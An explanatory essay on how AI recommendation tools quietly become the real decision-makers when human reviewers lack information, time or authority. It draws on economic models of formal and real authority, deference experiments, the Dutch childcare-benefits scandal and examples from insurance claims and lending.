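# How advisory AI tools become the real decision-makers in organisations

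## Advice, approval and decision

Many organisations use AI systems to advise staff on decisions that the staff formally make. A bank's system scores a loan application, and a credit officer signs the loan. A hospital's system marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a radiologist writes the diagnosis. A system whose output is officially advice is a *recommendation tool*. The person who receives the recommendation and has the formal right to accept or reject it is the *reviewer*.

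In some organisations, reviewers come to approve nearly everything the tool proposes because they lack the means to do otherwise or no longer try. The tool's output then determines most decisions, while the job descriptions, procedures manual and letters to customers still list a person as the decision-maker. Managers who believe that people are checking the tool will plan on that basis and have less reason to test it.

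### An insurer's claims desk

Suppose an insurer handles home-insurance claims. For each claim, a tool reads the policy, the claimant's form, the photographs and any tradesman's report, then recommends approving or refusing the claim and gives a one-line reason. The insurer neither pays nor sends a refusal letter until a reviewer signs.

An *override* is a decision that differs from the tool's recommendation, such as when a reviewer pays a claim that the tool recommended refusing. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. If they override 4 in every 100, the override rate is 4% and the agreement rate is 96%.

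Suppose the tool recommends refusing a claim for water damage on the ground that the damage came from a slow leak, which the policy excludes. One reviewer opens the plumber's report, reads that a pipe burst, and pays the claim. Another signs the refusal without opening the report. Both sign the same form, and either letter to the claimant will imply that a member of staff considered the claim, but only the reviewer who read the report decided anything. Tony Bader, a technology executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the recognised right to make a decision, from *real authority*, which is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right.

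Saying that a tool has authority is shorthand for saying that the outcome follows its output. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) insist in *Humans in the Loop* that people shape that output. Someone chose the training data, and someone set the confidence level at which the insurer's tool switches from "approve" to "refuse". Those people can affect thousands of claims, but none of them looked at the burst pipe.

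### What "human in the loop" means

People usually describe the insurer's set-up as having a *human in the loop*. The phrase appears in laws, sales brochures and company policies, and it has at least two meanings.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person's position by their causal role in the decision. A person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and *on* the loop if the process runs by default but they can step in to stop it or change the result. The insurer's reviewer is in the loop because no decision goes out without their signature. If the insurer instead carried out every recommendation after 24 hours unless the reviewer objected, the same reviewer would be on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more distant position, *over* the loop, where people set the objectives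 and review performance in aggregate.

Baum and Laux define being "in the loop" to include any compulsory sign-off, however routine it becomes. They say that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. Crootof and her co-authors also deliberately define the phrase to cover rubber-stamping, because laws so often put people into these positions without making sure they can do the job. Other scholars reserve the phrase for people with meaningful influence over the result.

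The narrow causal sense of "in the loop" is more useful because it specifies where a person sits in the workflow and leaves open who decides the outcome. But brochure readers tend to assume the richer sense. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, link this mix-up to a confusion between information and control. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is giving you information and normally expects no action from you, whereas an engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine. Wilson and colleagues would like people to stop using the metaphor for decision systems, which seems unlikely now that it is so common in policy.

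### Silent delegation and three things that resemble it

*Silent delegation* is a shift of real authority from reviewers to a tool without approval from anyone with the power to give it. The term does not imply that anyone hid the shift. Some existing terms are close in meaning. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for including people as little more than a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. Both terms describe a situation, while silent delegation also refers to how it arose, through an unapproved shift of authority.

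Automation that management openly approves can produce the same outcomes as automation an organisation drifts into. Suppose the insurer's executive committee votes to let the tool settle all claims under €500 with no reviewer. All real authority over small claims passes to the tool, but the committee had the power to hand it over, and could set a limit, name someone to watch the error rate, and take the authority back. An insurer that drifts into the same position has none of those arrangements, because on paper its reviewers are already checking the claims. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is running on its own and apply oversight to match.

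It is hard to tell a reviewer who agrees because the tool is right from one who has stopped deciding. If a tool is right on 97 claims in 100, a reviewer who catches every mistake overrides 3% of claims, while one who signs everything unread overrides none. That gap narrows as the tool improves. A reviewer who overrode three of the 100 claims at random would also have a 3% override rate. When people approve most outputs unchanged, Kasneci and Kasneci warn against conflating a strong model with a ceremonial review.

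The *counterfactual test* separates them by asking whether the final decision would have changed if the tool had recommended the opposite. The reviewer who read the plumber's report would have made the same decision, because the pipe burst whatever the tool recommended, while the reviewer who signs without reading would have decided every claim differently. The EDPS similarly reasons that a process has in effect become automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. On a finely balanced claim, a sensible reviewer might let the tool's advice decide the matter, as they might with a respected colleague's advice, so a changed decision on one such claim proves little. Changed decisions are stronger evidence that the tool is the real decision-maker when the files clearly support one outcome.

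Some reviewers distrust the software, work from the file and never read the recommendation, so real authority has not moved. Yet the insurer's records may look much as they would under silent delegation, since a competent reviewer and a competent tool will agree about most claims even if neither influences the other. An agreement rate of 95% therefore cannot show whether the tool settles every claim or none. The counterfactual test again distinguishes the two cases.

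### What a reviewer needs in order to decide

A reviewer needs information, time and the authority to overrule.

Information means knowing enough about the claim and the recommendation to tell whether the recommendation is right. The insurer's reviewer needs the photographs and the plumber's report as well as the tool's one-line reason, and enough knowledge of policies and plumbing to understand them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with human review of AI systems in software work, lists the evidence, its provenance and the machine's uncertainty among the things a reviewer should have when deciding.

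A reviewer has enough time when the approval window is longer than a competent reviewer needs for the case at hand. If the window is shorter, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes removing the action from the approval queue, on the grounds that an action does not belong in a queue nobody can properly work through.

A reviewer has authority when their overrides take effect and they can make them without suffering for it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a job description that explicitly allows the reviewer to override the system, and a formal way to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". It also includes a maximum workload for each shift, so that reviewers have enough time.

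Why should the loss of any one of these be enough to make approval nominal? Follow a single wrong recommendation through the claims desk. The tool proposes refusing the burst-pipe claim. For the claimant to get the money, the reviewer has to be able to see that the refusal is wrong, has to see it before the next file is due, and has to have a "pay" button that leads to a payment. These are links in a chain, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a complete lack of another:

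- A reviewer with a free afternoon and full authority, but with nothing on the screen except "refuse: gradual leak", can only guess. Overriding at random would change some outcomes, but it would not be a judgement about the claims.
- A reviewer with the whole file and full authority, but forty seconds per claim, never reaches page six, where the plumber's report is.
- A reviewer who has read everything and is sure the pipe burst, but whose overrides go to a supervisor who always restores the tool's answer, knows the right decision and watches the wrong one go out.

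That last reviewer has a choice that only seems to make a difference. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls this a pseudo-option and gives the example of a stop button that does not work.

In practice, the conditions affect one another. More time can give a reviewer more information, if the reviewer is free to telephone the plumber. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can reduce both knowledge and power, since a reviewer who has only a split second to override can barely use that option. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, which fits the claims desk. Three minutes may be ample for a cracked window but far too short for a house fire, so in one morning the same reviewer may decide some claims and only sign the rest.

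Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee a decision either. Sterz and colleagues require four things of an effective overseer: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to authority, and access to knowledge corresponds to information. Self-control and intentions depend on the person, and the insurer cannot supply them. A reviewer who could check the tool's recommendation may still show *deference*, adopting it without an independent reason to prefer it. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

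### Why organisations keep a reviewer

If the tool is good, the insurer could save money by dropping the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, from slowing a system down to protecting jobs. Four reasons for keeping the reviewer matter most on a claims desk.

The obvious reason to have a person approve a tool's output is to catch errors. Tools go wrong on unusual cases, and a person may notice that a case is unlike those the tool learned from. Another reason is the law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for systems the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The paper stresses that the article requires an ability to override, which a person's mere presence does not satisfy.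 Other rules require less of the person. Some rights under EU data-protection law apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated processing, so human involvement can take a decision outside those rights. Wilson and colleagues worry that people affected by such a decision may learn very little about that involvement.

The insurer also wants to reassure the public, since claimants like to hear that a person looked at their case. Crootof and colleagues describe a "stand-in" role, in which the person's presence serves as proof that someone has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not the person does anything useful. Wilson and colleagues call the publicity built on this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Finally, an organisation wants a named person who can give reasons, face a complaint and bear the consequences of a bad decision.

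These purposes require very different things of the reviewer. To catch errors, a reviewer needs information, time and authority. To give honest reasons for a decision, the reviewer needs to understand how the tool reached its answer but, as Crootof and colleagues observe, doesn't need the power to change it. Reassuring people and absorbing blame may require only that someone be present and sign. An insurer's reviewers can therefore stop catching errors entirely and still serve the other purposes well enough that no one complains.

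The reviewer can then become what Madeleine Elish, who studies how people assign responsibility for automated systems, calls a *moral crumple zone*. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an event may fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. The term refers to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver, but here the human operator takes the blame and the technological system's reputation is protected. Elish says this can happen by accident or by intention. Crootof and colleagues add that it also shelters the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent the harm.

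Blaming a reviewer is sometimes fair. Crootof and colleagues accept that someone with "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision might legitimately be held responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues go further and argue that moral responsibility consists of causal power, knowledge and self-control together. On either view, blame for an approval is fair under largely the same conditions that make the approval a real decision. The reviewer with forty seconds per claim did not meet those conditions. When the claimant with the burst pipe complains, the file will show that reviewer's name under the refusal but not who set the time allowed per claim.

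## Formal authority and real authority

A reviewer who has forty seconds per claim and signs whatever the tool proposes may be behaving sensibly. If they can't tell which recommendations are wrong, overriding some by guesswork would do more harm than signing them all. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets out the standard economic model of this behaviour in human hierarchies, and much of it also applies to claims review.

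### When it makes sense to accept a proposal unread

In the model, a superior holds the formal right to decide and a subordinate can only propose. They face several possible projects, at least one of which would be very bad, and at the start neither can tell the projects apart. Each then puts effort into finding out, and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. An informed subordinate then proposes a project, and the superior decides.

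An informed superior picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate thinks. An uninformed superior does best to accept the subordinate's proposal. It may not be her favourite, but it is worth something to her on average, whereas she would gain nothing by doing nothing and might pick a bad project if she chose blindly. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and say that the subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior could reverse any decision. They see the pattern at every level of a firm, up to boards that approve what executives bring them.

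The same model applies to an AI tool if the reviewer takes the superior's place and the tool takes the subordinate's. The reviewer is informed about a case with probability *p*, and the tool independently has a proposal with probability *t*. The reviewer's best choice scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and the tool's choice scores *a* on average. The table gives the possible outcomes and their shares when *t* = 0.95.

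| What happens | Share of cases | Value | Share if *p* = 0.6 | Share if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is informed and decides | *p* | 1 | 60% | 10% |
| The reviewer is uninformed and accepts the tool's proposal | (1 − *p*)*t* | *a* | 38% | 85.5% |
| The reviewer is uninformed and the tool has no proposal | (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) | 0 | 2% | 4.5% |

Multiplying each share by its value and adding the results gives an average payoff of *p* + (1 − *p*)*ta*, before deducting anything for the reviewer's effort.

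### A large shift that barely shows in the results

Suppose the tool's choices are worth 90% of the reviewer's best, so *a* = 0.9. With *p* = 0.6, the average payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.942. With *p* = 0.1, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.870. The tool's share of decisions rises from 38% to 85.5%, while the average payoff falls by less than 8%.

The payoff changes so little because a reviewer who stops being informed has a fallback that is nearly as good as real judgement. The fallback is worth *ta* = 0.855 on average, so losing real judgement in a case lowers the expected payoff for that case by only 0.145. A manager who tracks the quality of outcomes would see a slight dip, which a stormy winter or new staff might explain equally well. The payoff doesn't subtract the cost of reviewers' time, so the time they save could even turn the dip into a gain in the accounts.

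This only works if the tool is good. With *a* = 0.5, the same fall in *p* takes the payoff from 0.79 to about 0.53, and somebody would notice. An average can also hide differences that matter to individual claimants, such as the one with the burst pipe. A value of 0.9 could describe a tool that falls slightly short on every claim, or one that is perfect on nine claims and worthless on the tenth.

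Aghion and Tirole point to overload as a cause of lower *p*. In their model, the superior's burden depends on the total attention she gives all her subordinates, so supervising more of them leaves less for each. If the tool performs equally well at any caseload, her best total effort stays constant and is spread over more files. *p* therefore falls in inverse proportion to the caseload, and giving each reviewer six times as many claims lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1.

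Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who starts checking only after the proposal arrives, while the decision loses value with each delay. Suppose each minute of checking gives her a 1% chance of finding the answer. Each minute of delay loses 0.9, the value of going ahead with the proposal, whereas finding the answer adds only 0.1 to each minute that remains. Checking is then worth starting only if the decision has more than 900 minutes (15 hours) of useful life left. Otherwise she does best to approve without looking. This fits a suspicious card payment better than a water-damage claim, which loses little by waiting a few days.

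### Why people check less as the tool improves

So far *p* has fallen because of outside pressure, but reviewers can also choose to check less. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to study whether a firm should give the right to decide to a human employee or to an AI that serves the firm's interests. One of their results applies when the employee keeps that right.

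The employee's effort sets *p*, the chance that they learn the answer for themselves. Let *q* be the AI's capability, meaning the chance that it identifies the firm's preferred option. The employee's own favourite option is worth 1 to them and the firm's favourite is worth 0.9, a figure known as *congruence*. An employee who learns the answer gets 1. One who doesn't can fall back on the AI, which is worth 0.9*q* on average. The gain from being informed is therefore 1 − 0.9*q*, and it shrinks as the AI gets better. If effort costs *p*²/2, then each small increase in *p* costs *p* times that increase, and the employee stops where cost and gain are equal:

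*p* = 1 − 0.9*q*

Effort falls from 0.55 at *q* = 0.5 to 0.145 at *q* = 0.95, even though the employee keeps the right to decide. Keeping that right raises effort slightly, because if the AI held it instead, effort would be 1 − *q*, or 0.05 for the better AI.

The roles here differ from those on the claims desk because the employee is the firm's agent and the AI stands in for the boss. But the equation has the same form as the one for Aghion and Tirole's superior, and in both cases whoever holds the right to decide has less reason to investigate when the fallback is good.

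As *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the AI's share of decisions, (1 − *p*)*q*, grows from 22.5% to 81%. If the employee had kept working as hard as before, the share would have reached only 43%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the employee working less hard, and the rest from the AI having more to propose. The employee's gross payoff rises from about 0.75 to 0.88, so in this case there is no drop in payoff to prompt an investigation.

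These numbers are only illustrative. With a quadratic cost and no AI, the formula gives *p* = 1, meaning that the employee fully understands every case, which doesn't happen on any real claims desk. The formula also implies that a mediocre AI can be worse than none. If the employee's favourite option is worth 0.9 to the firm, the firm gets 0.9 with no AI and only 0.72 with an AI of capability 0.5. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might deliberately limit an AI's reliability, or even adopt a biased AI, to keep its employees putting in effort.

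In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 applications for a maths-heavy software job. Some used an AI that was right about 85% of the time, while others used one that was right about 75% of the time, and they were told which one they had. Recruiters followed the better AI on about 74% of candidates and the weaker one on about 53%. Those with the weaker AI also spent about ten seconds longer on each application.

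That partly fits the theory. In the model, recruiters with no AI should have worked hardest, but they took about 20 seconds per application, almost the same as those with the better AI. The experiment mainly found that a visibly fallible tool made people look harder than they otherwise would. The evidence that this improved their decisions is weak. The gap between the two groups was well within chance on a simple count of right and wrong answers, and borderline significant on a scale that also weighted answers by confidence.

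*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,501 people each judged 30 statements true or false with the help of an AI's stated probability. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Yet the reduced effort made their own judgements only slightly less precise, and more informative AI predictions still improved their accuracy overall. So people do put in less effort, but the steep decline in the formula is probably too pessimistic, at least for a task lasting under an hour.

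### Why the agreement rate can't settle it

An insurer's records of recommendations and decisions don't contain *p*, but they are enough to calculate an agreement rate. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one rough measure of real authority.

Suppose a tool is right on 97% of claims, and a reviewer who never looks at its output is right on 98%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 95% of claims, even though the tool has no influence. If the reviewer then starts approving the tool's recommendation on some share *f* of the claims without reading them, and judges the rest as before, the agreement rate becomes *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.95. When *f* reaches 80%, agreement is 99%. The reviewer has given the tool real authority over four-fifths of the claims, but the agreement rate on the manager's dashboard has risen by only four percentage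 points.

Estimating *f* from the agreement rate requires knowing how often the reviewer would have agreed anyway. Dell'Acqua had a control group of recruiters who worked without AI, but doesn't report how often their choices matched what the AI would have recommended. The 74% figure for recruiters with the better AI therefore doesn't show how many of those candidates they would have judged the same way alone. In the trial described in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician decided one randomly chosen case without the AI, which gave the researchers unaided decisions to compare with its advice. The estimate of unaided agreement has to be accurate, though. In the insurer's case, if the true rate were 97% instead of 95%, the estimate of *f* would drop from 80% to 67%. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of persuasive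 AI, recommends more direct measures, such as how far people move from an initial judgement towards the system's recommendation.

Accuracy is no better as a guide to whether people are following the AI. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. But they weren't copying it. They did better than the AI where it was unsure and worse where it was confident, and the two differences nearly cancelled out.

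### The counterfactual test on hard cases

The counterfactual test can also measure the tool's real authority, as the share of cases in which reversing the recommendation changes the decision. For the reviewer who signs some claims unread, that share is exactly *f*.

A reviewer cannot judge the same claim twice with fresh eyes, so a practical test of the AI's influence is to vary its recommendation at random across reviewers or comparable cases and compare the decisions. An Anthropic trial, discussed with the evidence on deference, did this. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, with 400 employees enrolled in workplace pension plans in South Korea. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and could then revise their choices. About 37% of the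 difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios, where 0% would mean that people ignored the advice and 100% that they copied it. However, the participants had already committed to a first choice before seeing the advice. A claims reviewer usually sees the recommendation before forming a view, so the figure might well be higher in claims review.

A reviewer who reads every file properly may still agree with the tool 99% of the time. As on the burst-pipe claim, reversing the recommendation would hardly ever change this reviewer's decision, so the tool determines almost none of the outcomes. Aghion and Tirole likewise hold that an informed superior has real authority even when her choice coincides with the proposal. The test still has one weakness, which is that a reversed recommendation is often obviously wrong. A reviewer who would catch "refuse" on a plainly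 valid claim may let a more plausible mistake through, so passing the test is better evidence of protection against gross errors than against subtle ones.

A reviewer who overrides 5% of recommendations at random adds no independent judgement, despite having five times the override rate. If the recommendations were reversed, every decision would reverse too, including the overrides, because each override is just the opposite of what the tool recommended. In a randomised trial, this reviewer would pay 95% of the claims that the tool recommended paying and 5% of those it recommended refusing. The measured effect of the recommendation would be 90 percentage points, and chance would account for the rest. If the tool is right on 97 claims in 100, the random overrides lower accuracy to about 92%. An insurer that set its reviewers a minimum override rate might get this behaviour.

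It is harder to tell who decides when the tool provides a shortlist. Suppose the insurer has forty approved repair firms, the tool lists three for each claim, and the reviewer picks one after investigating all three. If the reviewer still picks the same firm when the list is reordered, the reviewer seems to be deciding among the three, but the tool has already excluded 37 firms that the reviewer never considered. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options can gain real authority even though managers sign off. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) make the same point about research in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, where an actor that controls which hypotheses or evidence others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

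The test still works if it varies what the tool contributed, which here is the shortlist. On a sample of claims, the insurer could show reviewers all forty firms and count how often they pick one that the tool would have left out. If that seldom happens, the shortlist does little more than save time. If it happens often, real authority is divided between the tool, which determines the candidates, and the reviewer, who chooses among them. An insurer that wants to correct the problem then needs to look at how the tool makes its shortlists.

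### Where the models fit badly

In Aghion and Tirole's model, *a* is below 1 because the subordinate favours projects that are easier to carry out or better for their career. An AI tool has no career, and its *a* is below 1 because it makes mistakes or because someone gave it the wrong objective.

This changes the conclusions considerably. In the original model, a superior who loses control gets something in return, because a subordinate who expects fewer reversals works harder and so has more to propose. Aghion and Tirole even find that a firm should keep its superiors somewhat overloaded, which makes their promise not to interfere credible. That argument for overload does not apply to a tool, whose *t* stays at 0.95 whether the reviewer reads every file or none. The insurer's gain from a lower *p* is cheaper reviewing.

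The vendor of an AI tool may have interests, though. Park describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation hands judgement to an AI system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The organisation can change its prompts and workflow but not the values the vendor trained into the model. Park compared versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, from before and after the training that instils those values. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances warranted it. Some of the authority that seems to belong to the tool may therefore belong to its vendor.

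In the models, an uninformed superior can also do nothing, which is a neutral choice. A claims reviewer has no such option, because an unpaid claim is in effect a refused one. But Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if the subordinate's information is verifiable, even an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the project isn't one of the harmful ones. A reviewer could likewise decline to sign any refusal that arrives without the supporting page of the file. Checking one page takes far less time than reading the whole file.

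The most doubtful assumption is that people know the quantities involved. Athey and colleagues, for example, assume that the employee knows how capable the AI is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan ask whether someone who supervises a machine through repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, can work out if its recommendations are better than their own. According to a summary by ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both are professors, the supervisor's working context can itself prevent them from finding out. This could easily happen at the insurer. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claimant who then gives up, nothing in the file will suggest that the tool or the reviewer made a mistake.

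Reviewers may also misjudge *p*. Of the statements that Agarwal and colleagues' participants marked as definitely false, 29% were true. The participants gave the AI's predictions roughly the right weight but trusted their own information too much, and they would have scored higher by following the AI whenever it was fairly confident. Dell'Acqua saw something similar among recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong. They were told it was more than 99% accurate, but they still departed from its advice on about 15% of candidates. People like this keep more real authority than the models predict, and they make worse decisions as a result. But those recruiters had used their tool for only about an hour, and a claims reviewer who has seen one be right for two years may trust it too much.

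## Losing the information needed to disagree

Overload and reduced effort lower *p*, the reviewer's chance of finding the right answer, but *p* can also be low for a diligent reviewer with a light caseload. The tool may give no reasons, or it may not show the important page. Perhaps nobody knows how past refusals would have turned out. Or the reviewer may have lost the skill of reading the evidence.

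### A score without reasons

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 to 2019 its benefits office, then part of the tax administration, used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications staff should check before each month's payments.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model that the Dutch tax administration used to select childcare benefit applications for checking. The administration trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery, and gave it a risk score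 between 0 and 1. For years, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8. They couldn't see which indicators had produced the score, and the tax administration confirmed that the officials didn't know why the model had selected a case.

An official who knows that a file stands out because the nursery is 80 kilometres from the family's home can ring the parents and ask, but one who knows only that the score is high has to search the whole application for something wrong. Until the end of 2019 the office also applied the rules so strictly that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a fault as trivial as a missing signature on the childcare contract could lead it to stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had already paid.

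Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. Amnesty International describes evictions, illness and divorces. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and the official handling the file couldn't have explained why the model had picked them. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, as the Dutch IT news site Computable reported.

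The missing reasons probably caused only a small part of this harm. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal. The benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, later examined what happened to the people the model selected, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had flagged nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases, so a flag did not always lead to a refusal. Of the people the model flagged, the government recognises about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. It had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so most victims must have got into trouble some other way.

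The office also compared 600 childcare files flagged by the model with 600 selected because the sums were large. Officials treated the two groups much alike, and sometimes treated the second worse. By law, they had to send a reminder before stopping the benefit of a parent who hadn't fully answered a request for documents. They sent a reminder in 71 of the 221 such cases flagged by the model, and in only 14 of the 197 in the other group. This suggests that the harshness came mainly from how officials handled any file they checked, while the model determined whose files those were.

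That conclusion needs some caution because the office was investigating itself. Two outside professors validated the design and results, but nobody reassessed whether the individual decisions were right. Accounts also differ on the immediate effect of a flag. Amnesty International says flags suspended payments, whereas the office says they delayed payment only on new applications and that existing benefits continued at the old rate during the check.

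### Do explanations help?

The obvious remedy is to attach reasons to the output. With a list of indicators, Dutch officials would have known that citizenship counted towards the score, and one of them might have objected. The law sometimes requires an organisation to explain a decision to the person affected, but a reviewer needs the reasons before signing.

It is less clear that reasons help a reviewer catch a wrong recommendation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for human oversight and say only that explainability "may be" a prerequisite for it. They argue that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An explanation could make errors easier to detect, but it does not give a reviewer expertise they lack.

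*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites two experiments with different findings on how well explanations prevent over-reliance on AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that forced people to think, for example by making them answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, did more than simple explanations to stop them accepting wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took less effort than solving the maze.

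The maze result makes sense for insurance claims. Suppose the tool recommends refusing the burst-pipe claim and adds three fluent sentences about how this kind of staining usually comes from slow seepage. The refusal now sounds better, but the reviewer has nothing new to check. Park worries about this kind of output, a proposed action that comes with a plausible justification and suits a busy manager's timetable. If the tool instead writes "Refuse, because page six of the plumber's report describes corrosion", the reviewer can turn to page six and see that the report says the pipe burst.

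Even a checkable reason is limited because it usually points to evidence for the recommendation. The tool might cite a photograph that shows old staining. The reviewer checks the photograph, finds the reason accurate, and signs the refusal without learning that the file also contains a plumber's report.

### What the tool leaves out

Suppose the insurer replaces its forty-page claim files with half-page summaries written by the tool, and the summary of the burst-pipe claim omits the plumber's report. The reviewer reads about the staining and the policy exclusion, thinks it over and refuses the claim, which is sensible on the evidence shown. The Dutch officials at least knew that they hadn't seen the reasons for a score, but this reviewer doesn't know that anything is missing, so has no reason to look for it.

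The counterfactual test would not detect the problem if the insurer changed only the recommendation. A reviewer who saw "pay" above the same summary would notice the mismatch and refuse the claim anyway, which would look like independent judgement even though the refusal was based on the tool's summary. As with the shortlist of repair firms, the insurer has to vary what the tool contributed, in this case by giving some reviewers the full file.

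A second signature doesn't help if both reviewers read the same summary. In his World Economic Forum article, Bader similarly asks where constructive disagreement will begin if every team starts from the same machine-generated synthesis.

Ranking can also hide information. If a tool ranks 500 claims by suspected fraud and staff have time to check only the top 100, nobody checks the claim in 101st place. Reviewers who see only the top of a ranking can also lose their sense of what is normal. If one in ten childcare applications lacks a signature, whether or not the parents are honest, an official who sees only flagged files will find a missing signature in a tenth of them and may take it for a sign of fraud. Seeing some ordinary files would correct that impression, but in the Dutch system those had low scores and went through automatically.

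The tool's designers may also have replaced what the reviewer cares about with something easier to measure. Ji's examples are replacing need with a predicted cost and merit with a score. If a health service ranks patients for extra help by their predicted cost, a very ill person who rarely sees a doctor may rank low because their past care was cheap. A reviewer could see the full list, correctly ordered by predicted cost, and still not know who needed help most.

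### Refusals that leave no trace

Reviewers could make up for some of this lost information by learning from the results of past decisions, but the organisation usually can't record the result of every decision. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. The tool recommends approving 900 and refusing 100, and the reviewers follow it every time. Of the 900 borrowers, 855 repay and 45 default. Of the 100 refused applicants, 20 would have repaid, but nobody finds out, because they never got a loan.

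The table compares this tool with a much worse one that makes the same approvals but refuses 80 people who would have repaid.

| | Better tool | Worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repaid | 855 | 855 |
| Approved, and defaulted | 45 | 45 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 80 | 20 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy in the lender's records | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 applicants | 93.5% | 87.5% |

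When a lender rejects an applicant on the tool's advice, its records don't show whether that person would have repaid. Reviewers can see from each default that the tool was too generous to someone, but they have no way to see when it was too strict. After a few years, they may well believe that the tool only ever errs by being too lenient.

The gap in the records can also make good overrides look bad. Suppose the better tool recommends refusing 100 applicants, 80 of whom would default if they were given loans. A skilled reviewer approves ten of the 100, and eight of them repay. The default rate on these overrides is 20%, four times the 5% rate on loans the tool recommended, so a manager who compares those two figures might tell the reviewer to stop. But the records don't show that 80% of the whole group would have defaulted, so the manager can't see that the reviewer chose very well.

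Retraining the tool on the lender's own records doesn't solve the problem. If the tool overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people and the lender refuses nearly all of them, its records will contain hardly any evidence that the estimate is wrong. The Dutch model had a related weakness, because it gave high scores to applications that resembled ones previously classed as incorrect. If officials had classed an application as incorrect over a trivial fault, the model could learn to send them similar ones.

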